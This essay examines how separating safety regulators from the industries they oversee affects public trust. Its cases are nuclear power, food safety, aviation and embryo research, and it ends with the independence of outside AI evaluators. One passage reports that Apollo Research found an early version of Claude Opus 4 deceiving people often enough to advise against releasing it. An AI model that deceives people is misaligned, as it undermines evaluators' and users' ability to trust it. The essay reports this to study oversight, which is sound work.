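Many people who objected to genetically modified food accepted medicines made with the same techniques, and some experts called this irrational. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which reports the 1999 survey, explains that people will not accept a technology's risks if they see no real benefit in it. Gaskell, in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, adds that seeing no benefit may even make the risks look larger. Marris and colleagues think this explanation is too narrow, because their participants also believed that medicines were better tested and were monitored for side effects afterwards. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one it was reasonable to treat food and medicine differently.

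Group discussions show which arguments people use but not how common those arguments are. Wynne directed both this project and the Cumbrian study, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be. The discussions were very similar in all five countries, though, including those where the press had hardly covered the subject.

### How AIDS activists won a part in drug trials

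American AIDS activists of the late 1980s had much more success than the sheep farmers. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines how activists with no scientific training became credible to the researchers who ran drug trials.

Trials at the time often gave some patients a placebo, an inactive pill, and barred participants from taking other drugs. Patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment had reason to object. Martin Delaney, one of the activists, had earlier joined a trial of another drug that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped that trial because of side effects like this. Delaney thought the trade was fair, and according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, he wanted patients rather than doctors to judge which risks were worth taking. Doctors can estimate the chance of nerve damage, but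 they have no special authority on whether a dying person should accept it.

The activists also knew facts that the trial designers needed. Some patients who feared they were getting the placebo shared pills with other participants or took banned drugs in secret. In a hypothetical trial, 20% of untreated patients die, and a drug cuts this to 10%. If 30% of the placebo group secretly take the drug and 30% of the treatment group give their pills away, the death rates become 17% and 13%. The measured benefit shrinks from ten percentage points to four, and the researchers need about six times as many patients to detect it reliably. A less strict trial that patients were willing to follow could therefore produce better evidence and treat patients better.

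AIDS activists needed more than a correct argument to gain influence over research. They taught themselves virology and trial design well enough to argue with researchers in their own terms. They could also claim to speak for the patients researchers had to recruit, and they found allies among scientists who already thought the standard trials were too rigid. By the early 1990s, activists sat on committees that planned government-funded AIDS research.

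The farmers knew as much about their own subject as the AIDS activists did about theirs, but they had less leverage. AIDS trials needed willing patients, while the ministry could restrict a farm without the farmer's consent. Becoming expert also distanced some activists from the patients they represented, who could no longer easily follow or check what they said.

### When the public's worry is wrong

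In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper about 12 children in *The Lancet*, and Wakefield wrongly suggested that the MMR vaccine might cause autism. Many parents came to share this worry, some because they had seen the first signs of autism in their own child soon after the injection. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found no more autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated ones.

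The parents' observations could be accurate and still mislead them, because children receive the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism begin to show. Suppose, using invented round figures, that 600,000 children a year get the vaccine, that 1% of them are autistic, and that the parents of those autistic children first notice signs at a random time in the following year. Then about 500 families a year will notice signs within a month of vaccination, even if the vaccine has no effect. Parents know their child better than any doctor does, but only a comparison with unvaccinated children can show whether the vaccine made a difference.

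Taking a concern seriously therefore means investigating it, publishing the result and explaining it to the people who raised it. It cannot mean accepting every concern as true, because accepting the parents' concern about the vaccine would have left more children exposed to measles. Experts also cannot decide which concerns deserve attention by whether laypeople raised them. The farmers were right about fencing, and although the parents were wrong about the vaccine, a doctor had done the most to spread their worry.

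British officials who defended the vaccine were telling the truth, but less than two years earlier the government had admitted that BSE had probably killed people. Parents who remembered being told that beef was safe had a reason to discount assurances about the vaccine, and some of their children were harmed as a result.

### How AI experts and the public differ

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts had written or presented papers at AI conferences.

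| Share who say | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| They are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| They are more concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will probably benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| They are highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| They are highly concerned about people losing connection with each other | 57% | 37% |
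| They are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| They have little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

According to the deficit model, the public is gloomier than the experts because it knows less. Lack of knowledge may explain some of the gap. For example, 62% of the experts but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, though here the public was less worried than the experts. The two groups nearly agreed on inaccurate information and on the companies' conduct.

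The experts' own prospects may explain more. Three-quarters of them expected to gain from AI, and people who expect to gain can more easily accept job losses. Opinion also varied by employer, with 60% of experts at universities having little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those in business. Both groups know the technology, so much of the difference must come from their jobs or whatever led them to those jobs.

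The expert figures represent only the experts who replied, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024. Public opinion had hardly moved by June 2025, when half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence*).

With AI, people are again asking who will benefit. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), a survey of 2,000 British adults, 65% expected the economic gains from AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. The 65% may accept everything in a system card and still have this concern, because passed safety tests don't show who will keep the profits or who will pay for the harm.

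### Two ways of brushing aside a worry about AI

A warning can fail to answer people's questions just as a reassurance can. If a father asks what a chatbot might say to his daughter and hears that a future AI could kill everyone, his question hasn't been answered. If this happens often, he may conclude that the people giving the warnings don't care about his problem, and he may then pay less attention to the warnings.

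Some critics want people to stop discussing extinction from AI. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) examines a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research".

Other critics blame films for public fears about AI. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than from the state of the technology. Supporters of genetically modified crops had similarly blamed their opponents' fears on science fiction and a sensational press. But where people got an idea doesn't determine whether it is true, and someone may first learn of a real danger from a film. Films also don't explain well why some researchers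 share the worry. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

Many people seem to hold both kinds of worry. In April 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 American adults what they would say to the leaders of AI companies. Without prompting, 20% brought up AI escaping human control or causing some other catastrophe, and 29% brought up jobs and the economy. The respondents had agreed to talk to an AI, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country. Still, ordinary people raised the danger of catastrophe themselves, even though AI "going rogue" came last among twenty fears in Anthropic's survey.

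### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI causing a catastrophe, a second read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. All four groups then rated various outcomes.

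Reading about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which they still rated as more likely than catastrophe.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. Its reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so if reading about catastrophe does distract people from present harms, the effect is probably small.

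The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about extinction and more immediate dangers at the same time. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where the critics' argument is stronger. A participant can rate every danger on the list highly, but a legislature that spends a month on extinction has less time for deepfakes. The experiments also measured opinions right after participants saw a single set of headlines, and did not test how people react when they ask about one danger and hear about another.

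### The argument for leading with concrete harms

Some people who fear extinction from AI think campaigners should talk mainly about other things. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give this advice to groups that want stricter AI regulation. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. As evidence, they note that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after prominent warnings in 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

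A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures only how messages compare with each other, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so wording can matter a lot. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

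Even if the ranking is right, the strategy may not produce the laws its supporters want. Public anger about chatbots and children could lead to age checks, which would not stop a company from losing control of a more powerful system. Legal liability and independent testing could help with both problems, so campaigners would have to steer concern about children towards such measures.

The strategy could also damage trust. Parents may welcome a campaigner's help with chatbots, then learn that she is mainly afraid of extinction and chose to talk about children because the message tested well. They could reasonably wonder whether she exaggerated the danger to children, and whether she will keep helping once the law she wants has passed. She can avoid this by saying from the start that she worries about both, and by learning enough about chatbots and children to be useful to parents who don't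 share her fear of extinction. Judging by Hoes and Gilardi's results, mentioning extinction is unlikely to make those parents care much less about the harm to their children.

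## Separating safety regulators from the industries they oversee

The law has given some government agencies the job of both promoting an industry and regulating its safety. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture had to promote farming and keep food safe, and the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power and keep reactors safe. When such an agency calls something safe, listeners can't tell whether it is reporting what its inspectors found or helping the industry.

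Some agencies have both promoted an industry and regulated its safety. Reformers split them because a regulator with no duty to promote an industry has less reason to approve something dangerous, so its approval should be better evidence of safety. But the split will reassure the public only if people believe that it was real.

A hypothetical example shows how much that belief matters. A woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a new plant near her home is dangerous. The old agency would approve 90% of safe plants and 60% of dangerous ones, so its approval would lower her estimate only to 6.9%. A strict regulator would approve 90% of safe plants but only 20% of dangerous ones, so its approval would lower her estimate to 2.4%. She can't yet tell whether the new regulator is strict or is the old agency under a new name. If she thinks the two are equally likely, its approval lowers her estimate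 to 4.7%, even if it has been strict from its first day.

### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: building nuclear weapons, encouraging a private nuclear power industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000) describes how the first two jobs gradually damaged the agency's credibility in the third. Many of its officials worried more about regulating the industry too heavily than too lightly. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that "our great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the benefits of nuclear power.

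In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the Commission that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway, and the committee, though expert and independent, had no power to stop the project. The Commission could argue that there was still time to settle the open questions, because the group would need a second licence before starting the reactor.

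The worst damage to public trust came from a test that the Commission tried to hide. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system is supposed to flood the core with more. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested such a system on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it escaped through the break.

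The model differed from a commercial reactor, whose core was 144 inches long, in size and in many other ways. The Commission's staff took the result seriously but expected to solve the problem soon. The Commission tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the news would have helped opponents of new plants. In June 1971 the Commission published interim rules for emergency cooling, and its director of regulation said he was confident the rules would make the systems work.

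The news got out anyway, and the Commission then held hearings. They took up 135 days over a year and a half, produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and led to small but important changes to the rules. The technical problem may have been manageable, but the Commission had made it much easier to believe its critics' main accusation, that it put promotion ahead of safety.

By then even real concessions did little to restore trust. In June 1971 the Commission proposed to cut the radioactivity that plants could release by a factor of about a hundred, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. A student who heard a radiation expert from a national laboratory debate one of these critics said that the expert "sounds good but we can't believe him", because he worked for the government. The Vietnam War had made many Americans distrust the government in general, so the Commission's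 double role doesn't explain all of this distrust.

James Schlesinger, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to change how it behaved without changing its legal duties. In October 1971 he told the nuclear industry to expect the Commission to be a referee, not an ally, in the industry's political battles. Some environmentalists welcomed this, but disputes over reactor safety and nuclear waste continued.

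Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled safety, and a separate body, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, handled development. According to the NRC's *History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted the split, for different reasons. Critics compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, while President Nixon, facing an oil crisis, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. The NRC also took over the old regulatory staff's licensing work, so a sceptic could reasonably wonder how much had changed.

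Walker, who was the NRC's own historian, thinks the split made it harder for the goals of developing nuclear power to override judgements about safety. The NRC's handling of a large study begun under the old Commission supports his view. The study had concluded that nuclear accidents were a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures and plane crashes. After other experts criticised it, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. An agency with a duty to promote nuclear power would have found it harder to give up that reassurance.

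On its blog, the NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight" of the industry. Surveys from the time don't show that the public found the oversight more credible. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, reviewed about 230 American surveys, including a series that asked whether people agreed with these statements:

| Statement | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
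|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have confidence that government will see that nuclear plants are built safely | 58% | 54% | 47% | 42% |
| I have confidence that the engineers and scientists who design the plants know what they are doing | 64% | 59% | 57% | 54% |
| The government does a good job of checking on safety | not asked | not asked | 30% | 32% |

The series begins two years after the split, so it can't show whether the split raised confidence at first. Confidence in the government later fell, and by more than confidence in the engineers did. Most of the fall came after Three Mile Island, but views of nuclear safety had begun to worsen earlier. In Harris polls, the share of people who thought nuclear plants "not so safe" or dangerous rose from 18% in April 1975 to 28% in October 1978, mainly because people who had been unsure made up their minds.

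After the accident at Three Mile Island, the public judged the NRC more favorably than the company that owned the plant. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports a poll in which 44% of Americans rated the NRC's performance positively and 41% negatively, while majorities in several polls accused the company of concealing the danger. People evidently distinguished the regulator from the company. It is impossible to say whether they would have judged the old Atomic Energy Commission more harshly, since it never had to handle such an accident.

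Trust in the regulator also had limited influence on what people would accept. Rankin and colleagues found that people in the 1980 survey who thought the government checked safety well were more willing to have a plant within five miles of home. But general worry about safety and the wish to stop relying on Arab oil each mattered about twice as much as this belief.

Half a century after the split, the public seems to believe both the promoter and the regulator. In a 2023 poll, Bisconti Research's *Who Does the Public Trust on Nuclear Energy?* found that people considered both the NRC and the Department of Energy highly credible sources of information on nuclear energy. Bisconti polls for the nuclear industry, though, and it asked about information in general, not decisions on safety.

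Governments can also weaken this separation without repealing the law that created it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

### Food safety in Britain after BSE

By the late 1990s, the BSE affair had left few people willing to defend the Ministry of Agriculture's double role as promoter and regulator of the food industry. In 1997 Sheila McKechnie, head of the Consumers' Association, called for a food agency that people could trust, and said that confidence in the food industry was at an all-time low (Farmers Weekly's *Confidence in food at all-time low* (1997)). The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. It answers to Parliament through health ministers, and its board has a duty to put consumers first.

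The reform also let the public see more of the agency's work. The agency's board meets in public, and the law allows it to publish its advice to ministers. Officials would now find it harder to cut an awkward passage unnoticed, as they did from the scientists' paper on beef.

The agency's first chairman, John Krebs, argues that it increased public trust (Krebs, in *Establishing a single, independent food standards agency*). He was not a neutral judge, but the surveys are consistent with his view. The agency's first survey found that fewer than half of consumers were confident about food safety measures, which Krebs called "an unacceptably low level" in a statement quoted by Just Food. A year later, 71% of consumers had heard of the agency and about 80% of those trusted it, according to Hansard (2002). That is about 57% of all consumers.

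FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003) reports that concern about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002. But the disease was also becoming rarer in cattle, and concern about genetically modified food fell in the same period, from 43% to 36%. James and Marks's surveys show that British trust in the organisations responsible for biotechnology was also recovering in those years. The public may have been growing less worried about food with or without a new agency.

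Surveys from before the reform could help settle this, but the government seems to have had none. In 2002 an MP asked how confident the public had been in food safety arrangements in each year since 1997–98. The health minister, Hazel Blears, could cite only the agency's own surveys, first published in January 2001. *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker* (Bryson and Purdon, 2010), a review that the agency commissioned, confirms that the agency's yearly figures on trust begin in 2000.

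Their review also shows how much such figures depend on the survey. Measured trust dropped when the agency moved the question to a different survey in 2008. It was also well below measured confidence, perhaps because the trust question used a seven-point scale labelled only at the ends, while the confidence question labelled every point. Someone comparing the agency's trust score with another body's confidence score could easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference in reputation.

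The Food Standards Agency started another survey in 2020, which it says cannot be compared with the earlier ones. From 2020 to 2023, between 76% and 85% of respondents expressed confidence in the agency on three measures, including whether it could be relied on to protect the public from risks in food. The agency has therefore been highly trusted for most of its existence. We don't know how much higher this trust is than trust in the old ministry was.

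### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A second body was supposed to double-check the agency's inspections but did little. *Post-Fukushima Reforms within the Japanese Nuclear Power Sector*, by Han, Chin and colleagues, describes collusion between regulators and power companies that had blocked reform for decades.

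Many Japanese people doubted the regulators even before the Fukushima accident. In January 2007, after a series of accidents at nuclear sites, only 19% of people thought that the existing rules were sufficient to control nuclear power (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013, *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*). By July 2011, four months after Fukushima, this had fallen to 9%. An investigation ordered by the Japanese parliament later concluded that the accident was man-made, and that the operator, the government and the regulators had failed to meet basic safety requirements.

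Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 and placed it under the environment ministry. APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020) considers the guarantee of independence the most important part of the reform. The reform also moved regulation from several bodies to one, and the authority adopted a policy of openness on its first day. It has been strict about letting reactors restart, according to *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020). In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

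The new regulator therefore seems more trustworthy than the old one, but public trust has recovered slowly. In surveys reported by the economic research institute ERIA, the share of people who named the government as their least trusted source of information about a disaster rose from 22.7% before Fukushima to 59.2% after it. The share has since declined, but by 2019 it had not returned to its earlier level. In a survey from about the same time, reported by the nuclear industry association JAIF, only 17.6% said they would approve of restarting reactors that met the new standards, and 50.3% thought the public had not yet been won over.

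None of these questions mentions the new authority by name. Someone might think well of it and still oppose a nuclear plant on a coast exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis, or distrust the government because of how it handled the evacuation. Still, the results show that stricter standards under an independent regulator were not enough to win most people over.

Trust in a nuclear regulator can also rise without such a reform. Poortinga and Aoyagi found that the share of British people confident that their government regulated nuclear power adequately rose from 32% in 2005 to 41% in 2010, before Britain set up its Office for Nuclear Regulation. A simple comparison of trust before and after a reform can't separate a rise like this from the reform's effect.

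### How Boeing's employees came to check Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows that an agency can lose its duty to promote an industry and still depend on that industry's judgement. Until 1996 the FAA had a legal duty both to promote aviation and to regulate its safety. Congress removed the duty to promote after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida that year, killing 110 people. But the FAA continued to delegate many safety checks to manufacturers, so Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs on the government's behalf.

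The FAA had good reasons to let Boeing's engineers check aircraft on its behalf. They know Boeing's aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and hiring enough government engineers to repeat their work would be very expensive. American airlines also went almost a decade with hardly any passenger deaths under this system. But an engineer who checks an aircraft for the FAA while drawing a salary from Boeing has the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had.

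Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". It called the FAA's failure a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In a passage quoted by Good Morning America, the committee accused Boeing of not classifying MCAS as critical to safety, partly to avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training.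 Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that if an aircraft model could meet the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. Passengers wanted to know whether the aircraft was safe, and compliance alone could not establish that.

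In December 2020 Congress kept but tightened the system that lets company employees do checks on behalf of the FAA. The FAA now has to approve each of these employees, and companies may not interfere with their work.

Foreign regulators' behaviour shows how much trust the FAA lost among specialists. They had long relied on its certificates instead of repeating all its work. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX at once, and the European Union and many other countries followed while the FAA was still defending the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, European regulators completed their own review before clearing it two months later. This is in one respect stronger evidence than an opinion poll, because the regulators took on extra work and expense when they stopped relying on the FAA, but it doesn't show what passengers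 thought.

### Rules for embryo research before there was a disaster

The four regulators described above all changed after a loss of trust, but Britain set limits on human embryo research before any scandal forced it to. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on how to regulate the new techniques. The committee included doctors and a developmental biologist, Anne McLaren, as well as members from law, social work and theology.

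In 1984, most members of Warnock's committee recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation, and only with a licence. Three members opposed all such research, and their dissent appeared in the report. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears. It is the first sign of the body's axis, and after this the embryo can no longer split into twins. Other limits were also defensible, but Warnock later defended this one partly because everyone can count to 14. A limit of "early embryos only" would have left scientists to decide what counted as early.

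In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban research on human embryos, but the bill ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing authority with lay members, which inspected clinics and published yearly reports. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old.

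The resulting law made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory beyond the limit. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which opened in 1991. Neither its chair nor its deputy chair may be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those professions must make up fewer than half of the other members. Laboratories need a licence from the authority to do embryo research. In 2015 MPs voted 382 to 128 to let it license a treatment that uses DNA from a third person to prevent some inherited diseases, which suggests that they still trusted the system.

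Several things besides the committee's work helped to change the vote between 1985 and 1990. Scientists and patients campaigned hard. A few days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease, so MPs could see a benefit that had only been promised in 1985. The 14-day limit also did not restrict researchers at the time, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Two teams first got close to the limit in 2016, and both stopped their experiments because of it.

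The main dispute over embryo research was also moral rather than technical. Most people who objected wanted to know where scientists would stop, and weren't afraid of being injured, so a fixed limit addressed their concern. A nuclear regulator can't settle the public's main worry in the same way, because no law can guarantee that a reactor won't melt down. It can limit things that inspectors can measure, such as the radioactivity a plant releases, but people then have to trust that these limits are enough to prevent an accident.

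### What makes a separate regulator believable

The power to stop a project probably matters most. In Slovic's study, the most effective good news was that a citizens' board had legal power to shut down the nuclear plant, and 38.4% of students gave it one of the top two ratings. But the board was also described as local and as including critics, so the ratings can't show which of the three features impressed the students. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers on the Lake Erie reactor were independent experts, but they had no power to stop the project, and their doubts had no effect.

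Local power also has costs. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants needed an emergency plan drawn up with state and local officials. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, argued that nobody could evacuate Long Island if its new Shoreham plant had a serious accident, and the state refused to take part in the planning. Supporters of the plant replied that the plans did not require evacuating the whole island. The state eventually settled with the owner, who agreed not to run the finished plant, even though the NRC had already licensed it for low-power operation. Residents who feared the plant got what they wanted, but that didn't show the plant was unsafe.

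A regulator gains credibility from this power mainly by using it publicly. The woman in the earlier example thought her new regulator was equally likely to be strict or to be the old agency renamed. If a serious danger comes to light at another plant, a strict regulator has an 80% chance of closing the plant and the old agency has a 40% chance. If the regulator closes the plant, her belief that it is strict rises from 50% to 67%. If it leaves the plant open, her belief falls to 25%. A regulator that deals with the danger privately gives her no reason to change her mind, however well it does the job.

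Publication is therefore almost as important as the power itself, and it works best when it comes early. The Atomic Energy Commission's hearings on emergency cooling made far more information public than most regulators ever release, but they followed an attempt at concealment, and the headlines damaged the Commission further. The Food Standards Agency held its meetings in public from the start.

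Lay members can ask questions that experts often overlook, such as why a product is necessary, who would bear the risk and where the limits should be. But they probably would not have noticed that Boeing's MCAS software relied on one sensor. To catch that, the FAA needed engineers who understood the software and whose careers did not depend on Boeing.

Compulsory fees weaken the case for funding regulators separately from the industries they oversee, because a company can't withhold the fees to punish a strict inspector. The embryo authority gets most of its money from fees that clinics have to pay, and the NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from compulsory fees on the companies it regulates. A company would have much more leverage over a regulator that relied on voluntary contributions or whose inspectors were on its payroll.

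Formal separation alone has not reliably restored trust. Confidence in the American government's oversight of nuclear plants fell in the years after the split, most Japanese people remained unconvinced years after their country's reform, and the FAA's failure came more than two decades after it lost its duty to promote aviation. The Food Standards Agency has the best record of the four, but it has also been luckier. It has gone more than twenty-five years without another food disaster on the scale of BSE, while the Three Mile Island accident happened only four years after the NRC was created.

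## How independent the outside checks on AI companies are

The United States requires a licence to run a nuclear reactor, but neither it nor Britain requires one to run an AI model. Independent evaluators, meaning bodies outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims, examine many of the most powerful models, but mostly because the companies let them. In the European Union, however, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a powerful general-purpose model and require its maker to restrict or withdraw it there. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026.

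### Who the evaluators are

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

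Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In September 2026 the president ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

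METR is an American nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it substantial free access to their models. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026, roughly seven times what the American government gives CAISI in a year.

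| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | British government, £66 million a year | US government, $10 million a year | Donors, plus free use of models from companies |
| Who grants access | The companies, voluntarily | The companies, under voluntary agreements | The companies, voluntarily |
| What it may test | New models, including before release | Models before and after release, some with safeguards removed | Some unreleased models, companies' monitoring systems and their risk reports |
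| Whether it may publish without consent | Publishes its own research; testing terms are not public | Testing terms are not public; it has stopped publishing reports | Controls its conclusions, but companies have approved which confidential evidence it discloses |
| Whether it can stop a release | No | No | No |

On paper, CAISI has broad access to AI companies' models. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in renegotiated form. Developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

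Apollo Research, a British evaluator that specialises in testing whether models deceive people, also relies on companies for access to unreleased models. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which deceived people so often that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic disclosed this advice in its system card and released a later version in which it believed the problem was largely fixed. Apollo's warning may well have made the model safer, but Anthropic decided whether the fix was good enough.

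### How Britain lost access for 17 days

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute regained access after 17 days. It could do little in the meantime because it has no legal power to demand a model.

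British politicians had already been arguing about whether to give it that power. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a law (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing, saying that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

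Reynolds's worry is reasonable, because a company could launch a model everywhere else and leave Britain waiting. But if testing is voluntary, a company can withdraw its cooperation, and British users may then get the model on time without their government having tested it. The September episode also shows that the companies' goodwill is not enough, since another government can ask them not to cooperate.

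### An American evaluator with two jobs

CAISSI has a double role much like the one Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Publishing a serious fault in an American model would serve its evaluation work but make it harder to protect American companies' position abroad.

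Its leadership has been unstable too. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

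Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but more funding would not give the public more reason to believe that a model is safe if the centre's bad findings were never published.

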